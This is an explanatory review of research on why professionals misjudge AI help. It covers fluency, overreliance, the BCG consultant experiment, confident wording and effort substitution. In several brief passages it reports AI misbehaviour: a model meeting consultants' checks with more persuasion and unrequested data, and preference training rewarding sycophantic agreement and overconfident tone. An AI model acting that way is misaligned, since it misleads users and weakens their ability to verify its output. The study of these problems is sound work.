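# Why professionals misjudge AI assistance: fluency, reduced effort, complacency, anchoring and the sense of time

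## What does it mean to misjudge an AI tool's help?

People in many professions now use AI tools to write, program, diagnose and analyse. Most of these tools run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. The answers are often good and sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones can read just like the right ones. Users therefore have to keep judging the tool, and researchers in psychology, economics and human–computer interaction study how that judgment goes wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the subject back to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little).

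A user of an AI tool makes two judgments that are easy to confuse: whether the output is right, and whether using the tool made the work better or faster. A lawyer who looks up a citation is making the first judgment, and the same lawyer deciding whether to renew the subscription is making the second. The second is harder in one respect. The lawyer can check whether a citation exists, but judging the tool's value means comparing the brief with a version that was never written, the one done without the tool. For speed, the missing quantity is *counterfactual time*, which is how long the task would have taken under the other condition (here, without the tool).

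A user may judge an AI tool's output correctly, catching every false citation, and still believe that the tool saved an afternoon when checking the citations took just as long. Software developers in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People can also misjudge how much they are learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found no correlation between how much people learned while making decisions with AI support and how competent they felt. Overreliance on the AI was associated with slightly more enjoyment of the task, but the correlation of 0.1 is too weak to support much of a conclusion.

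### Confidence and reliance

A person's confidence in AI answers can be wrong in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated person rates a batch of answers as 80% likely to be right, about 80% of them are. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of how high it is on average.

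Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 questions right. A user who writes "80%" beside every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination. She knows how accurate the tool is, which helps her decide whether to pay for it, but not which answers to check. Another user writes "60%" beside each right answer and "50%" beside each wrong one. His calibration is very poor, but he could use his ratings to pick out all 20 errors.

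Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both properties in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 adults in the United States read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The calibration measure groups answers by participants' stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share correct across groups, giving larger groups more weight. The discrimination measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

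Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on discrimination. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old by now, so a specialist judging answers in her own field may well do better. Showing her the model's internal confidence would be of limited help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives 0.70 to 0.85 as the usual range for such signals on realistic factual questions. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require discarding more than half of its valid answers.

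Reliance is a behavior, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting AI output that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can also rely on a system because they want to save time or reduce their workload. A person in a hurry, for example, may follow advice that she half doubts.

Many experiments measure reliance by asking people to answer a question alone, then again after seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as switching from a right answer after wrong advice, and underreliance as keeping a wrong answer after right advice. If a person's first answer matches the AI's, the experiment can't measure her reliance.

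In the two-step design, people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, observe that many real decisions include no such first answer, and that making people commit to one may tie them to it. Results from the two-step design may therefore not apply to someone who opens the chatbot before thinking about the problem.

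### One hundred answers

The tool in the earlier example answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If the questions are yes/no, rejecting a wrong answer produces a right one. Someone who always follows the tool scores 80.

A second user is suspicious of the tool in general. She follows 90% of the answers but can't tell good from bad, so she rejects ten at random. She keeps 72 of the 80 right answers and rejects 2 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 74, which is six lower than if she had followed every answer.

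A third user rejects 14 answers, more than the second user, but he chooses them better. He rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and only 4 of the 80 right ones. He keeps 76 right answers, corrects 10 wrong ones, and scores 86.

The general rule appears in the work of Schoeffer and colleagues. Write *p* for the tool's accuracy and *A* for the share of its answers that a person follows. If the person cannot tell right from wrong, the expected score is

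*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.8 this comes to 0.2 + 0.6*A*, which reaches 0.8 when the person follows every answer. Each random rejection lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.6. If a tool does better than chance, a user who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can at best equal the tool alone. Even a user who can tell them apart perfectly will score below 80 if he follows fewer than 60 of these 100 answers, because he must then reject more than 20 right ones.

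On yes/no questions, rejecting an AI's answer improves accuracy whenever that answer is more likely wrong than right. With more options, the answer has to be even more likely to be wrong, since knowing that it is wrong doesn't tell the user which option is correct. In the multiple-choice data of Steyvers and colleagues, the models were right around 50% of the time overall, but 39% of the time on the questions where participants departed from the model's answer. Participants were therefore overruling somewhat less reliable answers, yet their own answers to those questions were right 33% of the time.

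Of the second user's 26 errors, 18 are wrong answers that she accepted and 8 are right answers that she rejected. By this count her main problem is overreliance, but advice to rely less on the AI would lower her score unless it also taught her which answers to doubt. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definitions of reliance because they lead to contradictions of this kind. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. They compare her result with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

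The split can be applied loosely to the 100 answers, with a perfect sorter as the ideal. A user who follows 90 answers can score at most 90, because at least 10 of the answers followed must be wrong. The second user therefore loses 10 points by following too many answers and 16 by following the wrong ones. The third user follows 86 answers and scores 86 out of a possible 94, losing 6 points by following too many and 8 by following the wrong ones. Perfect sorting is a stricter standard than that of Guo and colleagues, who ask only for the best use of the information at hand, but measured against it, both users lose more through poor discrimination than through following too many answers.

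There is also disagreement over what deserves praise. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) holds that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well without relying on it appropriately, since they are merely complying. This is a reasonable definition, but it needs care as advice, because the complier in the example scores 80 and the vague sceptic scores 74. Selective checking beats both, but it takes time, which the scores leave out, so the third user's six extra right answers have to be worth the work of finding them.

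### The consultant experiment

Some management consultants seem to have misjudged an AI tool in this way. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's individual-contributor consulting staff. The figures here come from the version in the journal *Organization Science*, not the 2023 working paper. The AI was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the experiment is a poor guide to what AI cannot do today. It is useful because it shows how skilled people behaved when a tool that was excellent at one job gave a plausible wrong answer on another.

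The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary of what AI does well, so two tasks may look equally hard to a professional and fall on opposite sides of it. About half of the consultants (385) worked on tasks inside the boundary. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it through 18 steps, including segmenting the market and writing a press release. The other 373 had a task outside the boundary. They had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes from a fictitious company to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews held details that changed the answer. The designers had checked in advance that GPT-4 would get the problem wrong if someone just pasted it in.

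Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people within each half to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in how to use it. The incentives were real but modest. Taking part in good faith counted towards the annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost that credit, and supervisors learned who was in the top 20%.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus training |
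|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the frontier** | | | |
| Quality, as graded (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Outside the frontier** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument, as graded (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, AI helped by every measure. On the brand problem, it lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, averaged over the two AI groups (the abstract's "19% less likely" means percentage points). Consultants with AI also finished sooner, and graders who did not know the correct answer found their arguments more coherent and persuasive, even among consultants whose recommendation was wrong. A consultant looking back would have seen a quick job and a polished memo, both of which suggest that the tool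 had helped.

Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, BCG's own account of the study, describe a training session of about 30 minutes in which participants heard about good practice, saw an example and tried the tool. Trainers also showed those who would face the brand problem GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and warned them not to rely on it for such tasks. Oddly, they did worse than the group that used the tool without training, 60% against 71%, and spent less time. Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their skill with the tool, but it might equally have encouraged them to use it more. The gap between the two groups is also statistically weak (*p* = 0.08), so it is safer to conclude that a short course with an explicit warning failed to undo the harm. On the shoe tasks, training raised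 quality a little.

Most of the consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand problem reached the right answer, through their own analysis or further prompting, even though the problem was designed so that the model's first answer would be wrong. Of the unaided consultants, 16% got it wrong too. Subtracting that rate leaves roughly 14 errors per 100 untrained users and 24 per 100 trained ones that can be attributed to the tool. These figures come from a single problem, chosen because the model failed at it, so we can't infer from them how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work.

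These outcomes also don't measure what people believed. Correctness, grades and minutes show that some people relied on a bad answer, but not whether they felt sure of it or simply thought it good enough to hand in. BCG doesn't count hours in its appraisals as long as work arrives on time, which makes it less likely that people traded accuracy for speed. They may still have done so, because those on the brand problem could move on as soon as they had finished. Many participants told Candelon and colleagues that they had found GPT-4's rationale very convincing, which is some informal evidence that they believed it. Questioning the tool may not have protected them much either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* summarises a study in which a model responded to consultants' attempts to check its advice with more persuasion, including large amounts of data that nobody had requested.

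The same experiment also provides tentative evidence of the opposite mistake, underreliance. Mollick, one of the co-authors, writes in *Why great AI produces lazy humans* that most people on the shoe tasks just pasted in the questions and got very good answers. Others rewrote what they got, and Candelon and colleagues report that a submission fell, on average, about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% by which it departed from GPT-4's draft. If the drafts were better than the edits, these people relied on GPT-4 too little, presumably thinking they were adding value. The evidence is weaker than for the brand problem because participants chose how much to edit, and those with poor drafts had more reason to change them.

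### Candidate explanations

Several mechanisms could explain results like these, and more than one may affect the same person on the same task. Processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding something, may make a well-written answer seem truer than it is. Effort substitution means doing less work oneself because the output seems good enough to replace it, which is how Mollick interprets an experiment with professional recruiters. Checking output takes time and effort, and people may skip it when it looks like too much work. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means using a system's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Anchoring means that a figure or draft someone sees early pulls their later judgment toward it. People may misjudge time saved because work that feels easier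 also feels shorter, and because they don't experience how long the same task would have taken the other way. They may also take credit for what the AI did, and so misjudge both their own skill and the tool's. Underreliance has separate explanations, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention an inflated view of one's own ability and a distrust that lingers after a machine has made a mistake.

Some of the behaviour on this list may be sensible. If an error would take ten minutes to find and one minute to fix, a person who doesn't look for it has made a good decision, even though an experimenter would score the accepted answer as overreliance. Someone who rejects sound advice because she can't check it and will have to answer for the outcome may also be acting reasonably. To call either person mistaken, we need to know what they believed about the tool, how much an error would have harmed them, and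 how much work it would have taken to check.

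## Does fluent, confident wording make AI answers seem more reliable than they are?

Graders in the consultant experiment preferred the arguments of people who had used GPT-4 even when the recommendation was wrong, and many of the consultants found the model's reasoning very convincing. The wording may be part of the reason. Three features of an answer could make it more persuasive: how easy it is to read, how much certainty it expresses, and how long it is. People tend to lump these together as "fluency", but they can vary separately. "I think it might be Canberra" is easy to read but unsure, and a garbled answer can still contain the word "definitely". AI-written text also doesn't always rank high on all three. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that language models' explanations were harder to read and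 slightly less certain than people's.

### Why easy reading can feel like truth

In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some statements were easy to read against the background and others were harder. People answered "true" more often when the contrast was strong, according to the review by Reber and Unkelbach (2010), *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. A later account of the experiment, in *Processing of veracity cues*, adds that people called the faint statements true at about the rate of chance and the clear ones true more often than that, whether or not the statements were true. Contrast has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the ease of reading must have influenced the answers.

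Other ways of making a statement easier to process have a similar effect. People find an aphorism more believable when it rhymes ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when it doesn't ("flock conjointly"). They also find a statement more believable when they have come across it before. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants learned that everything one speaker said was false. They later judged those statements true more often than statements they had never heard, apparently because they had forgotten the speaker but still found the words familiar.

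The usual explanation is that people notice how easy a statement is to process but can't tell why. The ease might come from a clear typeface, a familiar fact or a well-written sentence. When they have no better evidence, they treat it as a sign of truth.

People can unlearn this habit, at least for a while. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants were trained on statements where all the easy-to-read ones were false and all the hard-to-read ones true. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. The reversal carried over when repetition, rather than colour contrast, made statements easier to process. Reber and Unkelbach compare this to reading murder mysteries, where an experienced reader knows that the obvious suspect didn't do it. Users of a good AI tool are unlikely to learn to distrust fluent answers, because most of the ones they check turn out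 to be right.

There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect in everyday AI use than in the laboratory. First, the effect is especially strong when a statement is surprisingly easy to process, for example when it follows several harder ones. A chatbot's prose is nearly always smooth, so readers are unlikely to be surprised by it. Second, people using AI know where the answer came from, and their opinion of the source may outweigh how easy the text is to read. In an experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants relied entirely on the source's credibility when they judged a statement. Adding a picture, which should have made the statement easier to process, made no difference. However, earlier work by other researchers had found that advice about a statement and repetition of it both affected judgments, so knowing the source doesn't always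 override fluency.

### What polish used to reveal

It can be reasonable to judge whether a statement is true by how easy it is to process. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that fluency is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has encountered are true.

Readers had another reason to trust polished writing. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the theory of costly signals, which holds that a signal is trustworthy when people who lack the quality it indicates find it too hard to fake. Articulate prose used to take education and careful editing, so it was some evidence of the writer's competence. A language model can now produce it with almost no effort from the user, whether or not the user understands the subject.

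As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of the reports a manager receives come from people who know their subject. If 80% of the experts' reports are polished and only 20% of the others are, then experts wrote 80% of the polished reports. Suppose everyone then starts using a chatbot, and the rates rise to 98% and 95%. Experts now write 98 of every 193 polished reports, or 51%, but a manager who still judges polish as before will think a polished report has an 80% chance of coming from an expert.

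If a single AI tool's answers are all equally polished, the polish can't help a reader tell the right ones from the wrong ones, but it could still raise or lower her opinion of the tool as a whole. Suppose the tool from the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time, writes so smoothly that everyone's confidence in its answers rises by ten percentage points. A user who would have been 80% confident is now overconfident at 90%, while a sceptic who would have been 70% confident is now at 80%, which is exactly right. Fluency therefore makes some users' calibration worse and others' better, without improving their discrimination.

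### Well-written fabrications

Zhang and colleagues use the term "Fluency Trap" for the habit of trusting polished writing as if it still took effort to produce. To test this, they asked 81 people to read three short summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rate each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate. Others contained inventions, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, but matched the accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style. Without labels, the fabricated summaries scored 6.28 on average and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43).

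This shows that people without expert knowledge failed to spot well-written fabrications. Every text was equally well written, so without clumsy versions for comparison, the study can't show whether the good writing was to blame. A reader who has never heard of the early Chinese dynasties can't tell that one of them is fictional, however badly the sentence reads. Among the unlabelled texts, the accurate one was always about quantum computing and the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha, so people may also have simply found claims about quantum computing harder to believe. The better evidence that good writing misled people is what participants said about their own reasoning, though people aren't always right about why they believed something. One found the summaries "believable and well written", and another judged accuracy by how the text was worded and flowed.

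The same experiment tested a display beside the text that showed how many of the text's claims had support, for example "5/5 claims verified". With the display, accurate texts scored 8.08 and fabricated ones 3.93, a far larger gap than people produced without it. However, the researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always correct.

An automatic version would have to calculate the score, and Zhang and colleagues built one. It splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each, and gives more weight to reputable and relevant sources. It also has the model answer the same question five times and compares the answers in pairs. In simplified form, the score is

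(share of pairs that do not contradict each other) × (strength of the evidence found),

where both parts lie between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 200 AI answers, of which 41 contained fabrications. Its discrimination was 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. The evidence part alone scored 0.47, partly because a web search can find plenty of support for a popular misconception. The consistency part did somewhat better at 0.60, but it misses any error that the model makes every time.

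Participants followed the display although they had no way of knowing whether it was reliable. This was a good decision in the experiment, where the display was always right. If a product showed the automatic score in the same way, its users might replace one unreliable cue with another.

Each participant also read one of the three texts under a plain "Made with AI" label. Zhang and colleagues argue that such labels make people discount accurate text as well as fabrications. But in their data, accurate texts scored higher with the label (6.70) than without it (5.78), although the topics again differed. *LLM or Human?* (2026) also found no such penalty in an experiment with research abstracts. Readers reported neutral trust when they had no information about AI involvement and positive trust when they did, even for abstracts written entirely by AI.

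### Does readability raise confidence?

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, directly measured people's impressions of readability. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science, about 80% of them students, to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference, and analysed the work of 297. Some participants received the original abstract of a published paper, and others received one that GPT-4o had written from the same paper's contents. Reviewers then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts, and participants could earn a $15 bonus if theirs was accepted.

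Among authors who didn't know who had written the abstract, those editing AI text changed about 63 fewer characters than those editing human text. They were also more confident that reviewers would accept the result, by 2.34 points on a scale from 0 to 50, and rated the abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 against 68.

Hazra and colleagues conclude that readability explains the extra confidence. They estimated the effect of AI authorship on confidence, then estimated it again while holding perceived readability constant. If the effect shrinks, readability may be the link between authorship and confidence. It fell by nearly half, from 2.34 to 1.25, and was no longer statistically significant. But when the researchers also allowed for gender and education, the effect was 2.24, almost as large as the original. The estimate of how much readability explains therefore changes greatly depending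 on whether those two factors are included.

A deeper problem with this kind of analysis is that the researchers randomly assigned who got AI text, but not who found it readable. Each author rated both confidence and readability, starting with confidence. Someone who was pleased with an abstract may have rated it higher on both. Someone who knew the topic well may have found the text easier to read and, for separate reasons, felt surer of the outcome. In either case, perceived readability would correlate with confidence without causing it.

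Believing a text can also make it seem easier to read. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants, who rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false. The difference disappeared when they didn't know whether a statement was true. Hazra and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar effect. When they told authors that an abstract was AI-generated, its readability ratings fell slightly (*p* = 0.06), although the text was the same.

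The authors were also rating their confidence that reviewers would accept the abstract, which is different from believing it was true. Readable abstracts may well have a better chance of acceptance, so it was reasonable to consider readability. When authors didn't know the source, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, so the extra confidence was probably unjustified, but it was small.

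A translation experiment comes closer to changing readability on purpose. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people a source text next to a translation. A language model produced one version, which was meant to be easy to read. The researchers made the other by revising that output by hand to keep more of the original content. If ease of reading drove people's judgments, they should have judged the readable version better.

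The more readable version didn't get higher marks for quality. Participants rated the faithful version higher for simple stories, and there was no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Participants apparently noticed what the readable version had lost only when they could follow the source. Because the two versions differed in content as well as style, readers of the difficult prose may have been drawn to the easier text and put off by its omissions in equal measure. Mao and colleagues didn't measure these influences separately.

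Results from video are no clearer. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) tested how the clarity of sound and picture in synthetic videos affected how credible people found the message. They rated it more credible when the speech was less distinct (6.22) than when the picture was less distinct (5.87) or the sound and picture were out of sync (5.81). This is hard to explain if people simply believe whatever is easiest to take in.

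A clean test would rewrite a set of AI answers, some right and some wrong, to be harder to read while keeping the facts, hedges and length the same. No published experiment on AI-written text seems to have done this. The case that readability makes AI answers seem more reliable therefore rests mainly on older psychology experiments, which varied only ease of reading but used single sentences and trivia. A professional reading a long AI answer has much more information for judging whether it is right.

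A professional may also react differently to polished wording. None of the experiments just described had professionals judge whether AI answers in their own field were correct, but Hazra and colleagues compared people by education. Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree edited AI abstracts less than human ones, while those with doctorates edited AI abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the peculiarities of AI prose, while less experienced writers mistake its smoothness for quality. This is plausible, though heavier editing may reflect taste in style as much as better judgment.

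### Certainty and length

The evidence on expressed certainty is stronger because researchers have varied it directly. Steyvers and colleagues did this in the second of two experiments, with 179 of their 301 participants. In the first, people who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second, the researchers prompted the models to write each answer in nine styles, which combined three openings ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, while answers without an explanation had about nine words.

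Each participant judged 40 answers and saw each in only one style. Wording had a large effect. For all three models, participants rated "sure" answers most likely to be right, followed by "somewhat sure" and then "not sure" answers. It is sensible to pay attention to hedges, but the experiment assigned the wordings regardless of the model's actual confidence, so "I am sure" was no indication of how confident the model was.

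People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 for discrimination with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Long explanations also contain more reasons, so people may have been responding to the reasons rather than the number of words, which would have been sensible if the reasons had been informative.

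Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed their existing ratings to see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where it happened to match, with "not sure" on answers in which the model had little confidence and "sure" on those in which it had a lot. In this subset, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own multiple-choice answers were no more accurate, however, perhaps because they seldom knew a better option.

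The choice of questions limits what these experiments can show, as do the lay participants and outdated models. The researchers picked some questions on which the models would have very low confidence and others on which they would have very high confidence. As a result, the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. People used to more accurate chatbots would have overestimated the models' accuracy here even if the wording had no effect on them. This weakens the finding that people trust the models too much in general, but it doesn't affect the comparison between wordings, because all of them appeared with the same questions.

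More certainty isn't always more persuasive. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote several versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, keeping the facts the same and the length similar but varying the degree of certainty widely. Readers rated a strongly assertive version no more credible than a heavily hedged one (3.42 against 3.78 out of 7). The assertive versions used phrases like "irrefutable fact", which many readers would find suspicious in a text about diet. The wording Steyvers and colleagues used, "I am sure that the answer is A", is much milder, which may be why it worked.

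Ghafouri and Ferrara also had an AI model rewrite each text 100 times in succession, each time using a fresh copy of the model given only the previous version. Readers found the rewritten texts more credible than the originals, both when the originals were hedged (4.42 against 3.78) and when they were assertive (4.31 against 3.42). They also found the level of confidence more appropriate. The rewriting made hedged texts more certain and assertive texts less certain, but it also changed the style and some of the content, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

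In another part of the same study, AI rewriting cut a news article from 195 words to about 50. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while readers of the AI version answered 42% correctly. They noticed that something was missing and rated the short version as less informative, so its shortness was a useful warning in this case.

### Confident wording in other languages

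Words like "probably" and "definitely" carry different weight in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) began by measuring how often models are wrong when they sound certain. They prompted GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 to answer thousands of multiple-choice questions, each with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o used a phrase expressing strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The smaller Llama model was wrong in about half of such cases across languages, and was no more accurate when it sounded sure than when it sounded unsure.

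They then tested how people react, recruiting 45 bilingual speakers for each language except Mandarin. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a reply that sounds certain | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
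| GPT-4o is wrong when it sounds certain | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| The two multiplied ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, which weakens the protection that the extra hedging should give. This is presumably because hedging is so common in Japanese that readers take it as only a weak sign of real doubt. Adding more hedges in every language would therefore affect users' reliance differently in each.

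The last row of the table multiplies the two rates. The result is the chance that someone accepts a wrong answer only if people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. Participants saw no actual answers, so they could not reject a wrong one for looking wrong. The error rates also come from a different set of questions. If GPT-4o is right 89% of the time when it sounds sure in English, accepting its answer to a trivia question may be a good choice.

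### How training can reward a confident style

If people prefer answers that sound sure, the training of language models may make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that people choose A is

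1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Suppose raters can't tell which of two answers is correct and pick the more confident one 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score confident answers about 0.4 higher than hesitant ones. Training then rewards the language model for sounding confident, whether or not it is right. When raters can check the answers, correctness also raises the score and may outweigh style. The pressure toward confident wording should therefore be strongest on questions that raters find hard to check, and users are likely to find many of the same questions hard to check.

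The evidence here for this mechanism is indirect. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models sound overconfident partly because human raters prefer certainty, and partly because models learn from online forums, where the questions sound highly confident and the answers are often hedged. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which preference training encouraged models to agree with the user even when that made their answers less accurate. That fault is related to overconfident wording but distinct from it, since a model can agree with someone in a hesitant tone.

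Some findings suggest that preference training doesn't simply teach models to sound as sure as possible. When Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash repeatedly rewrote texts in a study by Ghafouri and Ferrara, it toned down the most assertive ones by more than it firmed up the most hedged ones, and all of them ended up at a moderate level of certainty. Models may instead learn the tone that raters find most credible, and readers in that study did prefer the moderate versions. Models also seldom use words like "definitely" unless asked. According to Rathi and colleagues, they mostly state the answer plainly, and earlier research found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

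## Do people try less hard when the tool seems good?

Someone who isn't swayed by an answer's wording may still do less work because the tool is usually right, which is called effort substitution. The consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand problem finished sooner and made more mistakes than those without it. This fits the idea, but the experiment compared having AI with not having it. To learn whether people relax because a tool is good, a researcher has to give some people a better tool than others. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the consultant study's first author, had already done this with professional recruiters, starting from a mathematical model in which a better tool can lead to worse decisions.

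### A model of when to check

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, imagines a recruiter who has to decide whether each candidate is strong or weak. A machine gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. Strong candidates tend to score high and weak ones low, and the machine's precision, *a*, sets how strong this tendency is. A strong candidate scores below *s* with probability *s*^*a*, and a weak candidate scores above 1 − *s* with the same probability. When *a* is 1, strong and weak candidates are equally likely to get any given score, so the score is useless. As *a* grows, the machine approaches perfect accuracy.

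If a share *p* of all candidates is strong, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a candidate with score *s* is strong:

*P* = *p* × *s*^(*a* − 1) / (*p* × *s*^(*a* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1)).

The recruiter can go along with the machine without effort, or she can do the work herself and always get the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort of doing the work subtracts *C* from that. If she goes along with the machine, her chance of being right is *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Doing the work is therefore worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where the machine is fairly unsure.

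Suppose half of the candidates are strong and *C* is 0.2. When *a* is 2, the formula reduces to *P* = *s*, so the recruiter checks everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8 and trusts the machine about the rest. A strong candidate scores below 0.2 with probability 0.2², or 4%, and a weak one scores above 0.8 just as often. The recruiter is therefore right 96% of the time. This table shows the results of the same calculation for *a* = 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.

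| Machine's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Joint accuracy | Correct decisions per 100, minus the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 81 |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 84 |
| 82% | 39% | 95.7% | 88 |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 91 |

When the machine is worthless, the recruiter checks every candidate and never makes a mistake. As the machine improves, she checks fewer candidates, and joint accuracy falls at first because she misses more errors than the improvement prevents. Joint accuracy then recovers, and would return to 100% with a perfect machine.

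The recruiter in this model knows exactly how good the machine is, so she isn't making a mistake when she trusts it. When it is 90% sure about a candidate, trusting it loses her a tenth of a correct decision on average, while checking would take effort that she values at two tenths. The last column of the table shows that every improvement in the machine leaves her better off. Her employer may be worse off, because the employer wants accurate decisions and doesn't feel the effort of making them. Better information about the tool wouldn't resolve this conflict of interest.

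Suppose instead that the recruiter overestimates the machine, believing that it is right 87.5% of the time when it is right 75% of the time. She then checks only scores between one third and two thirds, joint accuracy drops from 96% to 89%, and her own payoff falls from 84 to 82. Underestimating the machine also lowers her payoff, but it makes her more accurate. If the machine is right 87.5% of the time and she believes that it is right 75% of the time, she checks half of the candidates instead of a quarter, and joint accuracy rises from 96.3% to 99.2%. Dell'Acqua proves that in this model distrust of the machine never makes decisions less accurate.

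That result, and much of the dip in the table, depends on the assumption that the recruiter's own work is always right. If she is never wrong, anything that tempts her to skip a check can only lower her accuracy. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that people make mistakes even when they try, and expects a J-shaped curve in that case, with accuracy dipping and then rising above its starting point. If checking takes the same effort but is right only 85% of the time, joint accuracy starts at 85%, falls to 81% with the 65% machine, and reaches 91% with the 87.5% machine. If checking also takes little effort (set at 0.05), the dip disappears, and accuracy climbs from 85% to 92% over the five machines. When the recruiter is fallible, distrust can also do harm, because it leads her to overrule a machine that is right more often than she is.

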